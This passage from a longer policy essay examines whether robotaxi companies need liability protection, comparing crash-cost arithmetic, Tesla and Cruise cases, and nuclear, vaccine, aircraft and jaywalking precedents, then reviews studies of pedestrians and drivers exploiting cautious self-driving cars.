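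Both can be true, because the public can wrongly blame a self-driving car for a particular crash and still judge the company fairly over time. The case for protection is strongest when a fleet has published its mileage, has a low injury rate and was in a crash that another driver plainly caused. It is much weaker when a company does not publish its mileage, because the public cannot misjudge a record it has never seen.

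## Whether liability holds back safe technology

A company whose cars crash less often than human drivers should pay less for crashes overall, unless each crash costs it far more than it would cost a human driver. Supporters of a liability shield expect crashes to cost it that much more. A rough test is to calculate how much more each crash would have to cost to offset the lower crash rate, then compare that figure with what courts have awarded.

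### The break-even point

Brad Templeton, the consultant who proposed doubled damages, put the cost of human crashes at about 6 cents a mile. Suppose a self-driving car has half as many crashes. If each costs the same as a human driver's crash, its maker pays 3 cents a mile. The maker is worse off than the human benchmark only if each crash costs it more than twice as much. For any reduction in crashes, the two bills are equal when the cost per crash rises by this factor:

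break-even multiplier = 1 ÷ (1 − reduction)

The 6 cents cancels out, so the multiplier doesn't depend on Templeton's estimate.

| Reduction | Source of the figure | Break-even multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | RAND's threshold for early release | 1.1 |
| 50% | The example above | 2 |
| 66% | Waymo's injury crashes per mile with a passenger | 2.9 |
| 82% | Waymo's injury crashes per mile | 5.6 |
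| 92% | Injury claims in the Swiss Re and Waymo study | 12.5 |

The last row is the most relevant to liability because it counts claims, but it includes only two claims, against an expected 26. The true rate could plausibly be as high as seven claims, which would reduce the multiplier to 3.7.

If a self-driving car crashes only 10% less often than a human driver, but each crash costs 12% more, its maker pays more than the human benchmark. Liability is therefore a much heavier burden on the barely safer cars that would be released early under RAND's model than on a fleet with Waymo's record.

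The calculation suits a robotaxi company but is less reassuring for a carmaker. In the earlier example based on Marchant and Lindor's argument, the carmaker's bill rose from $2.4 million to $10 million. It would break even only if each crash cost it less than a quarter of what a crash costs now.

A crash can also cost a company more than it would cost a private driver even when the jury is fair. California requires a private driver to carry only $30,000 of insurance for injuries to one person, while a robotaxi company must show that it can pay $5 million. If a driver with minimum insurance and no savings breaks the leg of the man between the vans, the man may collect $30,000 of his $100,000 loss. A robotaxi company found liable would pay all of it. That is a multiplier of 3.3, and the extra $70,000 is compensation he would otherwise have gone without.

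Insurance premiums understate the harm for the same reason. NHTSA estimated that crashes in 2019 cost the American economy $340 billion, or about 10 cents a mile. Including lost quality of life raised the estimate to nearly $1.4 trillion, or about 42 cents a mile. Part of what a company calls excessive liability may therefore be payment for the kind of harm that human drivers cause without paying for it.

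### What verdicts and settlements have cost

The award that supporters of a liability shield cite most often concerns driver assistance, not a self-driving car. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury put 33% of the blame on Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Judge Beth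 Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed.

Business groups and insurers supported Tesla's appeal in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), calling the verdict an "innovation tax". The victims' lawyers had argued that the car should have blocked Autopilot on that kind of road, watched the driver with a camera and braked for obstacles outside its lane. According to the brief, no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and Tesla might have avoided liability by leaving out driver assistance.

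That would be a perverse incentive, but it arises mainly where a person and a machine share the driving. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. Nobody can do that in a robotaxi, and a company can't avoid liability by leaving out the self-driving software, since the software is the product. The argument about hindsight still applies to robotaxis. A jury may judge a car designed in 2026 by features that became common in 2029, although Florida law requires courts to use the knowledge available when the company made the product.

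The brief also shows how unpredictable punitive damages can be. Florida normally caps them at three times the compensation. Tesla's supporters triple the company's own share, $42.57 million, for a limit of about $128 million. Bloom tripled the full $129 million that the jury awarded before dividing the blame, for a limit of $387 million. The $200 million award is within her limit but far above theirs. In another Autopilot case, also in 2025, a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages at all.

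Other outcomes are more mixed than the Florida award suggests:

- In 2023 a California jury cleared Tesla over a crash that killed Micah Lee and badly injured his two passengers. Their lawyers had asked for $400 million plus punitive damages, according to Carrier Management (2023), an insurance trade publication.
- In June 2026 Tesla settled a suit over a pedestrian killed in Arizona in 2023 by a car using its Full Self-Driving system, which still needs a supervising driver, as Chen (2026), in *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*, reported.
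- In September 2026 Tesla settled another fatal Autopilot case in secret, shortly before trial. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes that settlement to a judge's ruling that the name "Autopilot" was misleading and that Elon Musk's public claims could support a fraud case.
- A Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded in 2017, as Rabb (2026), in *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On*, reported. Nine-figure awards are a risk for ordinary carmakers too.

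The clearest figure for robotaxis comes from Cruise, which paid between $8 million and $12 million to the woman its car dragged in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2024). In February 2026, a San Francisco jury awarded $156,000 to a woman hurt in a crash with a human Uber driver, according to Exlitem. The Cruise payment is at least 50 times as large, far above any multiplier in the table. But the two women's injuries were not comparable, and Cruise was also paying to end a case about a crash it had described misleadingly. A fair test would compare robotaxi and human-driver claims for similar injuries, but confidential settlements make that very hard.

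Large awards matter most to small fleets. If human drivers had driven Waymo's 271.3 million miles, their crashes would have cost about $16 million, at 6 cents a mile. A settlement the size of Cruise's would equal half to three-quarters of that $16 million, and a single $243 million verdict would be 15 times the $16 million.

Over billions of miles, savings on ordinary crashes could cover an occasional enormous verdict. If Waymo spends 82% less than human drivers on ordinary crashes, it pays about 1.1 cents a mile, which is 4.9 cents less than the human benchmark. That difference would cover one $243 million verdict every 4.9 billion miles. Human drivers would have about 110 fatal crashes over that distance at the rate Teoh and colleagues found, and a fleet with a tenth of that rate would have about 11. The company would be worse off than the benchmark only if more than one in eleven of its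 fatal crashes led to a verdict as large as Florida's. At its pace in early 2026, however, Waymo would need almost 25 years to drive that far. A start-up with a few hundred cars could go bankrupt from one verdict even with an excellent safety record. It needs insurance against rare, enormous awards more than protection from ordinary claims.

Liability was a minor expense for Cruise, and losing its permits did the company far more damage. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reports that Cruise had more than $10 billion in operating losses, so even a $12 million settlement was about a tenth of 1% of that.

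### How juries may respond

Marchant and Bazzi predicted in 2020 that juries would be especially hard on self-driving cars and would award punitive damages more often and in larger amounts than in past cases about cars. They based this prediction on research on mock juries and the history of other products.

Part of Marchant and Bazzi's argument is that people tend to overestimate risks that are new, uncertain and outside their control, and that jurors use hindsight even when judges tell them not to. Suppose a car runs a red light because its software mistook a green balloon for a green signal. The company could say that nobody would have thought to test for balloons. Marchant and Bazzi expect a jury to answer that the company knew its cars would meet situations it had not foreseen, and put them on the road anyway.

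Jurors also dislike companies that put a price on safety. In 1999 a California jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.9 billion to people burned when a drunk driver hit their car from behind. The jury had learned that a safer fuel tank design would have cost $8.59 a vehicle, and had seen an old memo weighing such costs against deaths. The trial judge soon cut the award to about $1.2 billion. In experiments, mock jurors punished companies more for having done a cost-benefit analysis, and more still when the analysis put a higher value on life.

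The SELF DRIVE Act would require companies to write a safety case, and a victim's lawyer could show the jury the page about the risk that killed her client. A company might respond by writing less down, which would make its cars harder to regulate and probably less safe. Congress could address this narrowly by barring punitive damages that rest only on a company's honest analysis of a risk.

Some of the evidence favours the companies. Jurors may go easier on a technology that clearly prevents crashes. A company can also correct a fault across its whole fleet after one crash, so it should face fewer of the repeated failures that have led to waves of lawsuits. Complying with a credible standard helps too. Arizona bars most punitive damages when a government agency has approved the product, so NHTSA's planned driving tests might give companies some protection even if Congress never passed a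 liability shield.

Marchant and Bazzi also cite an experiment in which people judged two chemical companies equally reckless after each had two accidents, although one had made 10,000 trips and the other 50,000. They think this tendency to ignore mileage will help self-driving cars, which should have few crashes in total. But it may hurt the biggest operator, because Waymo's 183 injury crashes look worse than a small rival's 10 to anyone who ignores the distance driven.

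In their account, concealment is the strongest predictor of punitive damages, followed closely by exaggerated claims of safety. Both fit the Florida case better than fear of artificial intelligence does. The victims' lawyers attacked how Tesla marketed Autopilot, and in October 2025 the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. A company can largely avoid these risks by describing its cars accurately and handing over its data, and a cap on punitive damages would weaken its reason to do so.

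Marchant and Bazzi cite one estimate that makers' liability, passed on to buyers, would make up 5% to 34% of the yearly cost of owning a self-driving car. The motoring organisation AAA put the yearly cost of a new car at about $12,300 in 2024, so the range is roughly $600 to $4,200. At 6 cents a mile, human crashes cost about $900 over the 15,000 miles a year that AAA assumes. The estimate, which leaves out punitive damages, therefore runs from less than drivers pay now to more than four times as much, a range too wide to justify shielding makers from liability.

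### Whether existing law can cope

John Villasenor argued in a 2014 paper for Brookings that Congress did not need to settle liability before self-driving cars went on sale, because American courts had applied products liability to new inventions for half a century, adapting the rules as needed. He gave the example of electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. NHTSA credited it with saving more than 2,200 lives from 2008 to 2010, and it had spread without any unresolvable dispute over who should pay when it failed.

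Villasenor particularly opposed a federal law that replaced state liability rules. He argued that Congress would have to guess the right standard for a technology it had not yet seen in use, and would impose its mistakes on every state, whereas state courts can disagree with each other and learn from the results. He did accept one narrow protection for carmakers. If a customer pays another firm to turn an ordinary car into a self-driving one, the original carmaker should not be liable for that firm's work. He also expected federal safety standards to influence courts without overriding them.

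Stability control is a weak precedent for a robotaxi because a car with stability control still has a driver who can share the blame. Villasenor also expected that people outside the car would generally have no failure-to-warn claim, since the manufacturer had given them no warning and sold them nothing. Yet Benavides and Angulo were outside the car, and the Florida jury held Tesla liable partly for inadequate warnings to the driver. The law did adapt, but it left manufacturers more exposed to liability than he expected.

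His main prediction has held up well. Waymo grew from a test programme to more than 4,000 cars in 15 cities without a federal shield, in states where injured people can sue. Liability did not stop the company with the best published record, but it may have discouraged others that nobody has heard of, and Waymo's success can't show how many.

Research on other industries suggests that liability's effect on innovation depends on how large the liability is. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), compared American manufacturers with different liability costs. At low and moderate levels, companies with higher costs spent more on research and introduced more new products, probably because they were looking for safer designs. At very high levels, higher costs were associated with less innovation.

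*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, describes a clear case of liability harming innovation. After lawsuits over failed jaw implants around 1990, large chemical companies grew reluctant to sell materials to implant makers, since a small sale could expose them to huge claims. Implant patents fell sharply. A robotaxi company could similarly struggle to buy cheap camera parts if their maker feared lawsuits over crashes. In 1998, Congress protected the suppliers of implant materials but left victims free to sue the implant makers. A similar law for robotaxis could protect innocent parts suppliers without reducing what an injured pedestrian can collect from the robotaxi company.

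### The nuclear cap of 1957

In the 1950s insurers would cover a nuclear power station for at most $60 million. A government study had estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people and destroy $7 billion of property, and reactor makers told Congress they would not go ahead without protection. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the industry's total liability for one accident at $560 million. Private insurers would pay the first $60 million and taxpayers the rest. If total losses exceeded the cap, victims would depend on Congress for more.

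Congress later replaced most of the taxpayers' share with a pool, to which the operators of all the other American reactors must contribute if an accident exhausts the damaged plant's own insurance. By 2024 the insurance and the pool together could pay about $16 billion. Since 1966 the law has also made operators give up most of their legal defences after a serious release of radiation, so victims don't have to prove carelessness.

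The cap on nuclear operators' liability probably helped the first plants to open. In 1978 the Supreme Court accepted a lower court's finding that two groups of reactors would probably not have been built without it. But Japan made its operators liable without limit and still built more than 50 reactors, so a cap was not always necessary. Japan's government backed the industry, which may have mattered more than the wording of the law.

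Economists have disagreed widely about the cap's value to the companies. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that it was worth about $22 million a year for each reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their method in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 in 2008. The estimates differ because they depend on the chance of a disaster that has never happened in the United States.

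The effect on safety is just as hard to isolate, because operators have other reasons to prevent accidents. Losing a reactor costs an operator billions of dollars whatever the liability rule, and federal inspectors can close a plant. The pool may have helped a little, since each company pays for the others' accidents. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. After the accident, the industry set up its own body to inspect every plant, though probably more out of fear of tighter regulation than because of the pool.

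The cap on the nuclear industry's liability did not win public trust. Opponents have asked for decades why an industry that calls itself safe needs a cap, and the industry lost support after Three Mile Island despite two decades of protection.

Most robotaxi crashes, unlike reactor accidents, are small, separate and common enough for insurers to price. The exception is a faulty update or a hack that makes thousands of cars crash on one day. No insurer has experience of that, and California's $5 million requirement would fall far short of covering it. A shared pool for such an event, unlike a cap on ordinary claims, would copy the useful part of the nuclear law.

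### The vaccine fund of 1986

By the mid-1980s, parents were filing more than 200 lawsuits a year over the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Manufacturers left the market, and for a time in 1984 only one company was distributing the vaccine across the United States. Doctors had to postpone booster doses. Richard Manning's *Changing Rules in Tort Law and the Market for Childhood Vaccines* (1994) attributed most of a steep rise in the vaccine's price to litigation.

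Congress responded in 1986 by creating a compensation programme funded by a tax on vaccines, now 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents. An injured person must apply to the programme before suing the manufacturer. Applicants don't have to prove a defect, and if the injury is on an official list and began within a set time, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. The programme pays at most $250,000 for pain and a fixed $250,000 for a death. The Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that the 1986 law also bars all claims that a manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine.

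Lawsuits fell to a handful a year within about a decade, and the remaining manufacturers stayed. But the fund did not create a robust market. In 2001 and 2002 the country ran short of vaccines against eight childhood diseases, mainly because of production problems and companies leaving for other reasons.

Vaccines did not obviously become less safe after the 1986 law shielded their makers from liability. In the 1990s, a whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects replaced the old one for infants, although Japan had been using that type since 1981. The law also required doctors to report suspected injuries, which gave researchers data that private lawsuits would not have produced.

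Congress intended the fund to decide claims within 240 days, but the Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that claims filed since 1999 had taken five and a half years on average. Nora Freeman Engstrom, in *A Dose of Reality for Specialized Courts* (2015), found that cases had become adversarial, with experts arguing at length over what caused an injury. Paying claims without proof of a defect did not by itself persuade people that vaccines were safe, and opponents of vaccines cite the manufacturers' legal protection as proof of danger.

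A robotaxi fund would find it easier to establish causation than a vaccine fund, because a robotaxi records its collisions from several angles. A vaccine's role in a seizure can't be observed directly, and later genetic research found that many of the children in such disputes had an inherited form of epilepsy. But unlike a vaccinated child, who usually benefits from the vaccine, a pedestrian bears the risk of a robotaxi without getting a ride.

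Congress also acted after vaccine makers had left the market and doctors had run short of vaccine, whereas robotaxi companies are expanding. The case for giving them similar protection would need comparable evidence, such as insurers refusing cover or safe operators leaving because of claims. A compensation fund could still be worth having for the victims' sake, but then it should pay the badly injured in full.

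### The aircraft limit of 1994

American manufacturers delivered nearly 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna, the best-known of them, stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986 and blamed lawsuits. Small planes last for decades, so a manufacturer could face claims over an aircraft it had sold in the 1950s and no longer controlled.

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most suits against manufacturers over aircraft at least 18 years old. A new part starts its own 18-year period, and the limit does not protect a company that hid a known danger from regulators. After 18 years, the cost of a crash caused by an old design falls on the owner, the pilot, their insurers or the victims.

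Cessna resumed production, as it had promised. Deliveries by American manufacturers rose during an economic boom to about 2,800 in 2000, but this was still less than a sixth of the 1978 figure. The modest recovery supports Lawrence Truitt and Scott Tarry's 1995 argument that lawsuits were only one cause of the collapse, along with weak demand and competition from the huge stock of used planes.

In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok studied what happened when aircraft turned 18 and their manufacturers were no longer liable for accidents. Surprisingly, accidents became less likely. Owners and pilots seem to have taken more care once they could no longer count on a claim against the manufacturer. Tabarrok is also one of the two economists behind Marginal Revolution, the blog that argues against the trial lawyers on self-driving cars.

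This is the best evidence that a shield can improve safety, but it applies poorly to robotaxis. A plane's pilot decides whether to fly in bad weather, and its owner decides how to maintain it. In a robotaxi, the company makes both decisions, not the passenger, and the company would also have the shield. The law also dealt with very old products that their makers no longer owned, while a robotaxi company owns its cars, can update them overnight and will replace most of them long before they turn 18. The precedent fits a privately owned self-driving car better, particularly one whose maker has stopped supporting the software.

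People who propose copying the aircraft law seldom mention that its 18-year limit does not apply to anyone who was outside the aircraft. A farmer injured by a falling plane can still sue, however old the plane is. Congress limited only the rights of people who had chosen to fly. A faithful copy for robotaxis would leave a pedestrian hit by one with his full claim.

### How jaywalking became an offence

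Unlike the nuclear, vaccine and aircraft laws, which protected companies from lawsuits, jaywalking laws protected cars from pedestrians. Peter Norton, a historian on whom Stilgoe draws, traces their history in *Fighting Traffic* (2008). In the early twentieth century Americans walked, played and sold goods in the street, and judges generally held that a pedestrian had as much right to be there as a driver. When cars began to kill large numbers of people, many of them children, newspapers and city officials mostly blamed the drivers.

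The car industry became alarmed in 1923, when 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a device on every car that would limit its speed to 25 mph. Local dealers organised against the proposal, and voters rejected it. Car clubs and manufacturers then worked to change opinion about who belonged in the street. They paid for safety lessons that taught children to keep out of the road. An industry association offered newspapers free articles about local crashes, and the articles tended to blame the pedestrian. Campaigners popularised the word "jaywalker", from "jay", an insult for an ignorant person from the country.

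Los Angeles adopted strict rules for pedestrians in 1925, with the help of a traffic commission that car interests supported. A national model ordinance in 1928 spread similar rules to other cities. Contributory negligence was then the usual rule, so a new duty to cross at the corner also gave drivers a new defence against claims by injured pedestrians and their families.

It is unclear whether jaywalking laws made walking safer, because traffic lights, better brakes and driver licensing arrived over the same decades. Britain never made jaywalking a general offence. In 2023 about 6 pedestrians per million people died on British roads, against about 22 per million in the United States. This shows that a country can have much safer streets without jaywalking laws, but not that the laws are useless, since Americans also drive more, in larger vehicles and on wider roads.

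The campaign for cars won them acceptance by changing what people thought of the victims, and millions of people already wanted to own a car when it began. Its success might encourage someone who wants to repeat the method, but it is not an example of the public coming to trust a technology because it had become safer.

Some places have since relaxed their jaywalking laws. In 2021, Virginia barred police from stopping people for jaywalking alone, and Kansas City repealed its jaywalking offence. California followed in 2023. New York City legalised crossing outside crosswalks and against the signal from early 2025, after figures showed that more than 90% of the people ticketed in 2023 were Black or Latino. Pedestrians there who cross mid-block must still yield to traffic, so repeal removed the fine but did not give them priority or end arguments about fault after a crash.

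These repeals are too recent to show much about deaths, but they weaken the case for stricter crossing rules to help self-driving cars. Waymo drove nearly all its driverless miles in California after the state relaxed its law, and it reports that its cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. Stricter rules might still save robotaxi passengers some time, but they could also bring back the unequal enforcement.

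## Whether people take advantage of cautious cars

Stricter rules for pedestrians would do little for self-driving cars unless people exploit the cars, taking advantage of a machine's caution or cooperation in a way they would not with a person. Adam Millard-Ball, then a professor of environmental studies at the University of California, Santa Cruz, predicted in a 2016 article that pedestrians would do this. He treated crossing the road as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

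### The crossing game

Pedestrians usually give way to cars, even where the law gives pedestrians priority. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), a short summary of the article, Millard-Ball explains that pedestrians have far more to lose from a collision and that most won't risk meeting a drunk or distracted driver.

Suppose a pedestrian values crossing at once at 1, waiting at −1 and being hit at −1,000. These are the figures that Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022) use in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*. If p is the probability that the car yields, crossing is worth p − 1,000(1 − p) on average, and waiting is worth −1. She does better by crossing when

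p − 1,000(1 − p) > −1, or p > 999 ÷ 1,001 ≈ 99.8%

So she should wait if more than about one car in 500 would fail to stop. This threshold depends heavily on the value assigned to a collision. If that value is −1,000,000, which may be closer to how people weigh death against a few seconds' delay, she should cross only if fewer than one car in 500,000 would fail to stop.

In the same example, a driver loses 1 by yielding and 100 in a collision, so any driver who sees the pedestrian step out will brake. In this model, attentive drivers keep their priority only because a few drivers are inattentive, and the pedestrian won't risk stepping out in front of one of them.

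She has much less to fear from a self-driving car, provided it has room to stop. The man between the parked vans left the robotaxi too little room, and nobody who understood the game would try to exploit a car from there.

Some of what Millard-Ball predicts isn't exploitation, because pedestrians would only be using rights they already have. He told CityLab, in *How Driverless Cars Could Empower Pedestrians*, that people on foot have "many more rights than they actually assert". For example, a woman who has priority at a crosswalk might start using it because she trusts the car to stop.

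The cars are also cautious for a legal reason. Maclean's points out that a company that has promised to pay for its cars' collisions has a strong reason to avoid all contact with pedestrians. A liability shield might therefore lead fewer people to take advantage of the cars, but only by making the cars more dangerous to people who step into the road by mistake.

### Three futures for city streets

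Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* sets out three ways in which Millard-Ball said cities might change. In one, pedestrians cross wherever they like, cyclists ride in the middle of the lane, and cars drop their passengers at the edge of the city centre because driving through it takes too long. He writes in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* that, for a passenger, it would be like a street "filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children".

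In another scenario, the authorities keep traffic moving by fencing off the pavement, removing crosswalks and fining jaywalkers. Blame for collisions would then fall mainly on pedestrians, who would be breaking the law, and less on manufacturers. Car interests achieved something similar in the 1920s, though without the fences.

In the last case, people keep driving themselves because self-driving cars are too slow. This is the most worrying case for anyone who supports the cars because they save lives, since the cars would lose riders for being careful.

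Millard-Ball thought planners could use a pedestrian takeover to create better streets for walking. City officials who wanted fewer cars in the centre might be pleased to see pedestrians hold up robotaxis there, but the passengers and operators would call it obstruction.

He also expected the cars to take advantage of each other, a problem that no rule about pedestrians would help with. One car might cut in front of another that was sure to brake. He imagined 70,000 spectators leaving the Super Bowl, each with a car creeping round the block to avoid a wait.

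According to TransportXtra, his forecast for pedestrians holds only if they can recognise self-driving cars or meet few human drivers. Waymo's cars are easy to recognise by their sensors. But a pedestrian who steps in front of one on a wide street may still have to get past a human driver in the next lane, and the Waymo's caution doesn't protect them from that driver.

### How people treat a cooperative machine

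The crossing game assumes that people care only about their own time and safety, but many people wave a driver through or hurry across so as not to hold anyone up. Whether they would do the same for a machine depends on courtesy as much as danger, and economic games can test this without any traffic.

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, ran this experiment with participants in the United States. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated it in Japan and compared the results. In each country, about 600 people each played one online game, for small sums of money, against either a person or an AI program.

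In the Trust game, the first player can end the game immediately, which gives both players 30 points, or cooperate and let the second player decide. The second player chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves and none for their partner. Because the partner has already cooperated, the second player faces no risk, and their choice shows only whether they will give up 30 points, worth about 60 US cents, to reward a partner who trusted them.

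The second game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time. Each does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers had the AI cooperate as often as human players had in the same role.

| Share who cooperated | With a person | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player, United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust game, second player, Japan | 66% | 56% |
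| Prisoner's Dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |

Americans treated the AI worse than they treated people, but not because they expected less cooperation from it. In the Trust game, 83% of the second players had predicted that it would cooperate. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who exploited a cooperative partner rated their guilt at 1.5 on average if the partner was a person and 0.7 if it was an AI. Japanese participants who exploited an AI rated theirs at 2.5.

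In Japan, the gap between 66% and 56% was not statistically significant, but the study had only 23% power to detect a difference of the size it found there across the two games, so it would miss a real difference of that size about three times in four. There is better evidence that Japanese participants exploited the AI less than Americans did, since the difference between the countries was significant in the Trust game, though not in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Karpus and colleagues also caution that country of residence reflects many things besides culture.

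A more serious problem with applying this to traffic is that nobody gained from the AI's points. Taking them hurt no one, so an American who kept the 100 points may have reasoned sensibly. A robotaxi always has an owner and often has a passenger, and either can lose out when people take advantage of the car. Karpus and colleagues cite research in which people shared more with a computer when they knew that another person would receive its winnings. Pedestrians might therefore treat an occupied robotaxi better than an empty one, and Waymo's cars were empty for nearly half of their recent miles in California.

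Karpus and colleagues suggest that if laboratory behaviour carries over to the road, driverless taxis may catch on in Tokyo before New York. They also mention research in China that found people judged mistreating a self-driving vehicle more acceptable than mistreating one with a human driver. The United States and China already have large robotaxi fleets. Law and investment explain much of that, but people's willingness to exploit machines has evidently not been enough to keep robotaxis off the road.

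### Danger or automation

Şahin, Hemesath and Boll, at the University of Oldenburg in Germany, used virtual reality to try to separate two explanations for why people might step in front of self-driving cars. One is that people feel nothing for machines, in which case the problem may last as long as the cars do. The other is that the cars reliably stop, in which case people should treat a human driver the same way once they are equally sure that the driver will stop.

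The 36 participants, mostly young adults, delivered pizzas across a busy virtual street. Traffic came in two waves, about three seconds apart. Participants could cross in the gap before the second wave or wait until all the cars had passed. A delivery earned one point, or two if it was prompt. In urgent rounds, only participants who crossed early could earn the second point.

The researchers varied whether the first car in the second wave was self-driving or human-driven. They told participants in advance that self-driving cars would always yield and that human drivers might not. The estimated chance of crossing averaged 26% in front of a human-driven car and 73% in front of a self-driving one.

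Participants could also ask a human driver to stop, using a hand gesture and a button press, and the driver did so in half the trials. When Şahin and colleagues compared the self-driving cars with the human-driven cars that people could stop, the gap disappeared, with 72% crossing in front of human drivers and 71% in front of self-driving cars. This suggests that the cars' caution caused the gap, rather than their automation.

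The finding seems to conflict with the American Trust game, where people treated a machine worse although the risk was the same. One reason may be that software also drove the "human-driven" cars in the virtual street, so participants had nobody to feel guilty about. The comparison also made the danger equal, but people's manners still differed. They asked the human driver to stop before they crossed, while one participant said that he walked out in front of self-driving cars without even waiting for the light that showed they were braking. The experiment shows that safety matters a great deal, but it can't rule out that people also care less about delaying a machine.

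In some rounds a virtual police officer stood nearby. Participants knew that the officer might stop them if they held up traffic, and that they would then earn nothing for that delivery. When nobody else was in the scene, 38% crossed early, compared with 16% when the officer was there. In trials where the cars could be relied on to stop, the officer's presence cut crossing from 81% to 36%. A mother and child waiting at the kerb made no clear difference overall, although most participants said that in real life they would obey the rules in front of children.

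This suggests that enforcing an ordinary rule about crossing would work as well as enforcing a special one for self-driving cars, since the officer's effect did not differ reliably between the two kinds of car. If people exploit a car because it is cautious, they may also learn to exploit human-driven cars with good automatic brakes, which a law protecting only robotaxis would not cover.

The officer's effect also came from a fairly mild threat. Half the time the officer did nothing, and the worst outcome was a wasted delivery. But a city can't post an officer at every crossing, and the experiment doesn't show that a rarely enforced fine would have the same effect. Crossing was also legal in the game, so the officer deterred people from doing something they were allowed to do, which is a danger of real enforcement too.

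### What happens on real roads

Şahin and colleagues told their participants how the cars would behave, so that they would act like people who had lived with such cars for years. This probably affected the results. *In the driver's mind* (2024), a paper on overtaking, compares experiments on how small a gap drivers will accept in front of an approaching car. In two of them, researchers described the self-driving cars' behaviour to the drivers, who accepted shorter gaps than with human-driven cars. In several others, including the paper's own, researchers gave no such description and found no significant difference. People may therefore start to exploit self-driving cars only once they have learned how cautious the cars are.

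The best field evidence concerns drivers who have had some chance to learn how self-driving cars behave. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, used recordings made by Waymo's cars in American traffic to compare 706 lane changes just ahead of the Waymo with 3,172 just ahead of a nearby human-driven car. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of the human-driven cars. The difference remained among cars travelling at similar speeds.

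Drivers may have been exploiting the Waymo's caution, or they may have judged correctly that it would brake smoothly. Alhuraish and colleagues could not tell what the drivers intended. They also point out that Waymo's cars leave more space ahead of them, which may encourage people to pull in. The typical driver who cut in front of a Waymo was going about 7 km/h faster than the car, so the gap was growing, which makes a short gap less dangerous. The shortest gaps, under 5 metres, were also rarer in front of the Waymo, at 9.1% of cases against 14.4%. Overall, the recordings show people taking somewhat more room from a cautious car, but not cutting in without restraint.

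Fewer field tests have involved pedestrians. In one of the most realistic, *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) asked 27 people to cross 20 times each in front of a real self-driving vehicle whose software sometimes refused to give way. For safety, they limited the vehicle to 0.2 metres per second and made the participants take tiny steps. The pedestrians went first in 57% of the conflicts.

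Soni and Fox estimated from how readily pedestrians pressed on that the pedestrians minded a collision about as much as a three-second delay. In ordinary traffic, the researchers would have expected something more like millions of seconds. The vehicle was too slow to do much harm, and a person sitting in it could stop it at any moment and had to do so three times. Each time, the pedestrian said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the safety stop and would have been less aggressive without it. We can learn little about ordinary streets from the experiment, but it is good evidence that people push further when they know that somebody has made it safe.

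Some of this behaviour may come from curiosity rather than hurry. *Empowering Autonomous Shuttles with Next-Generation Infrastructure* (2024) describes a small self-driving shuttle that ran for three days at an indoor trade fair and passed a pedestrian crossing with its own signals. People walked out against a red light in 65 of 208 crossings, and in most cases they seemed to be testing the shuttle. Some held it up for more than 40 seconds on a trip that usually took under two minutes.

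They can't have saved much time, because the pedestrian signal was red for only about 18 seconds, on average, each time the shuttle crossed. Visitors to a technology fair are also unusually likely to want to see what a machine will do. A three-day fair can't show whether such people would lose interest after a few weeks of living with robotaxis.

### Blockades, vandalism and arson

Some people stop robotaxis to protest rather than to cross the road. In 2023, after city officials and residents had opposed round-the-clock service in San Francisco without success, some residents disabled the cars by placing orange traffic cones on their hoods, according to a copy of a Verge article. This exploited the cars' caution very effectively, since a human driver would have got out and removed the cone.

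The attacks that made the news were more violent. In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown set fire to a Waymo and destroyed it during Lunar New Year celebrations. Fortune (2024) quoted opponents of robotaxis who complained that the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles and were "a surveillance nightmare". These complaints explain why some people disliked the cars, but they don't establish why the crowd attacked this one.

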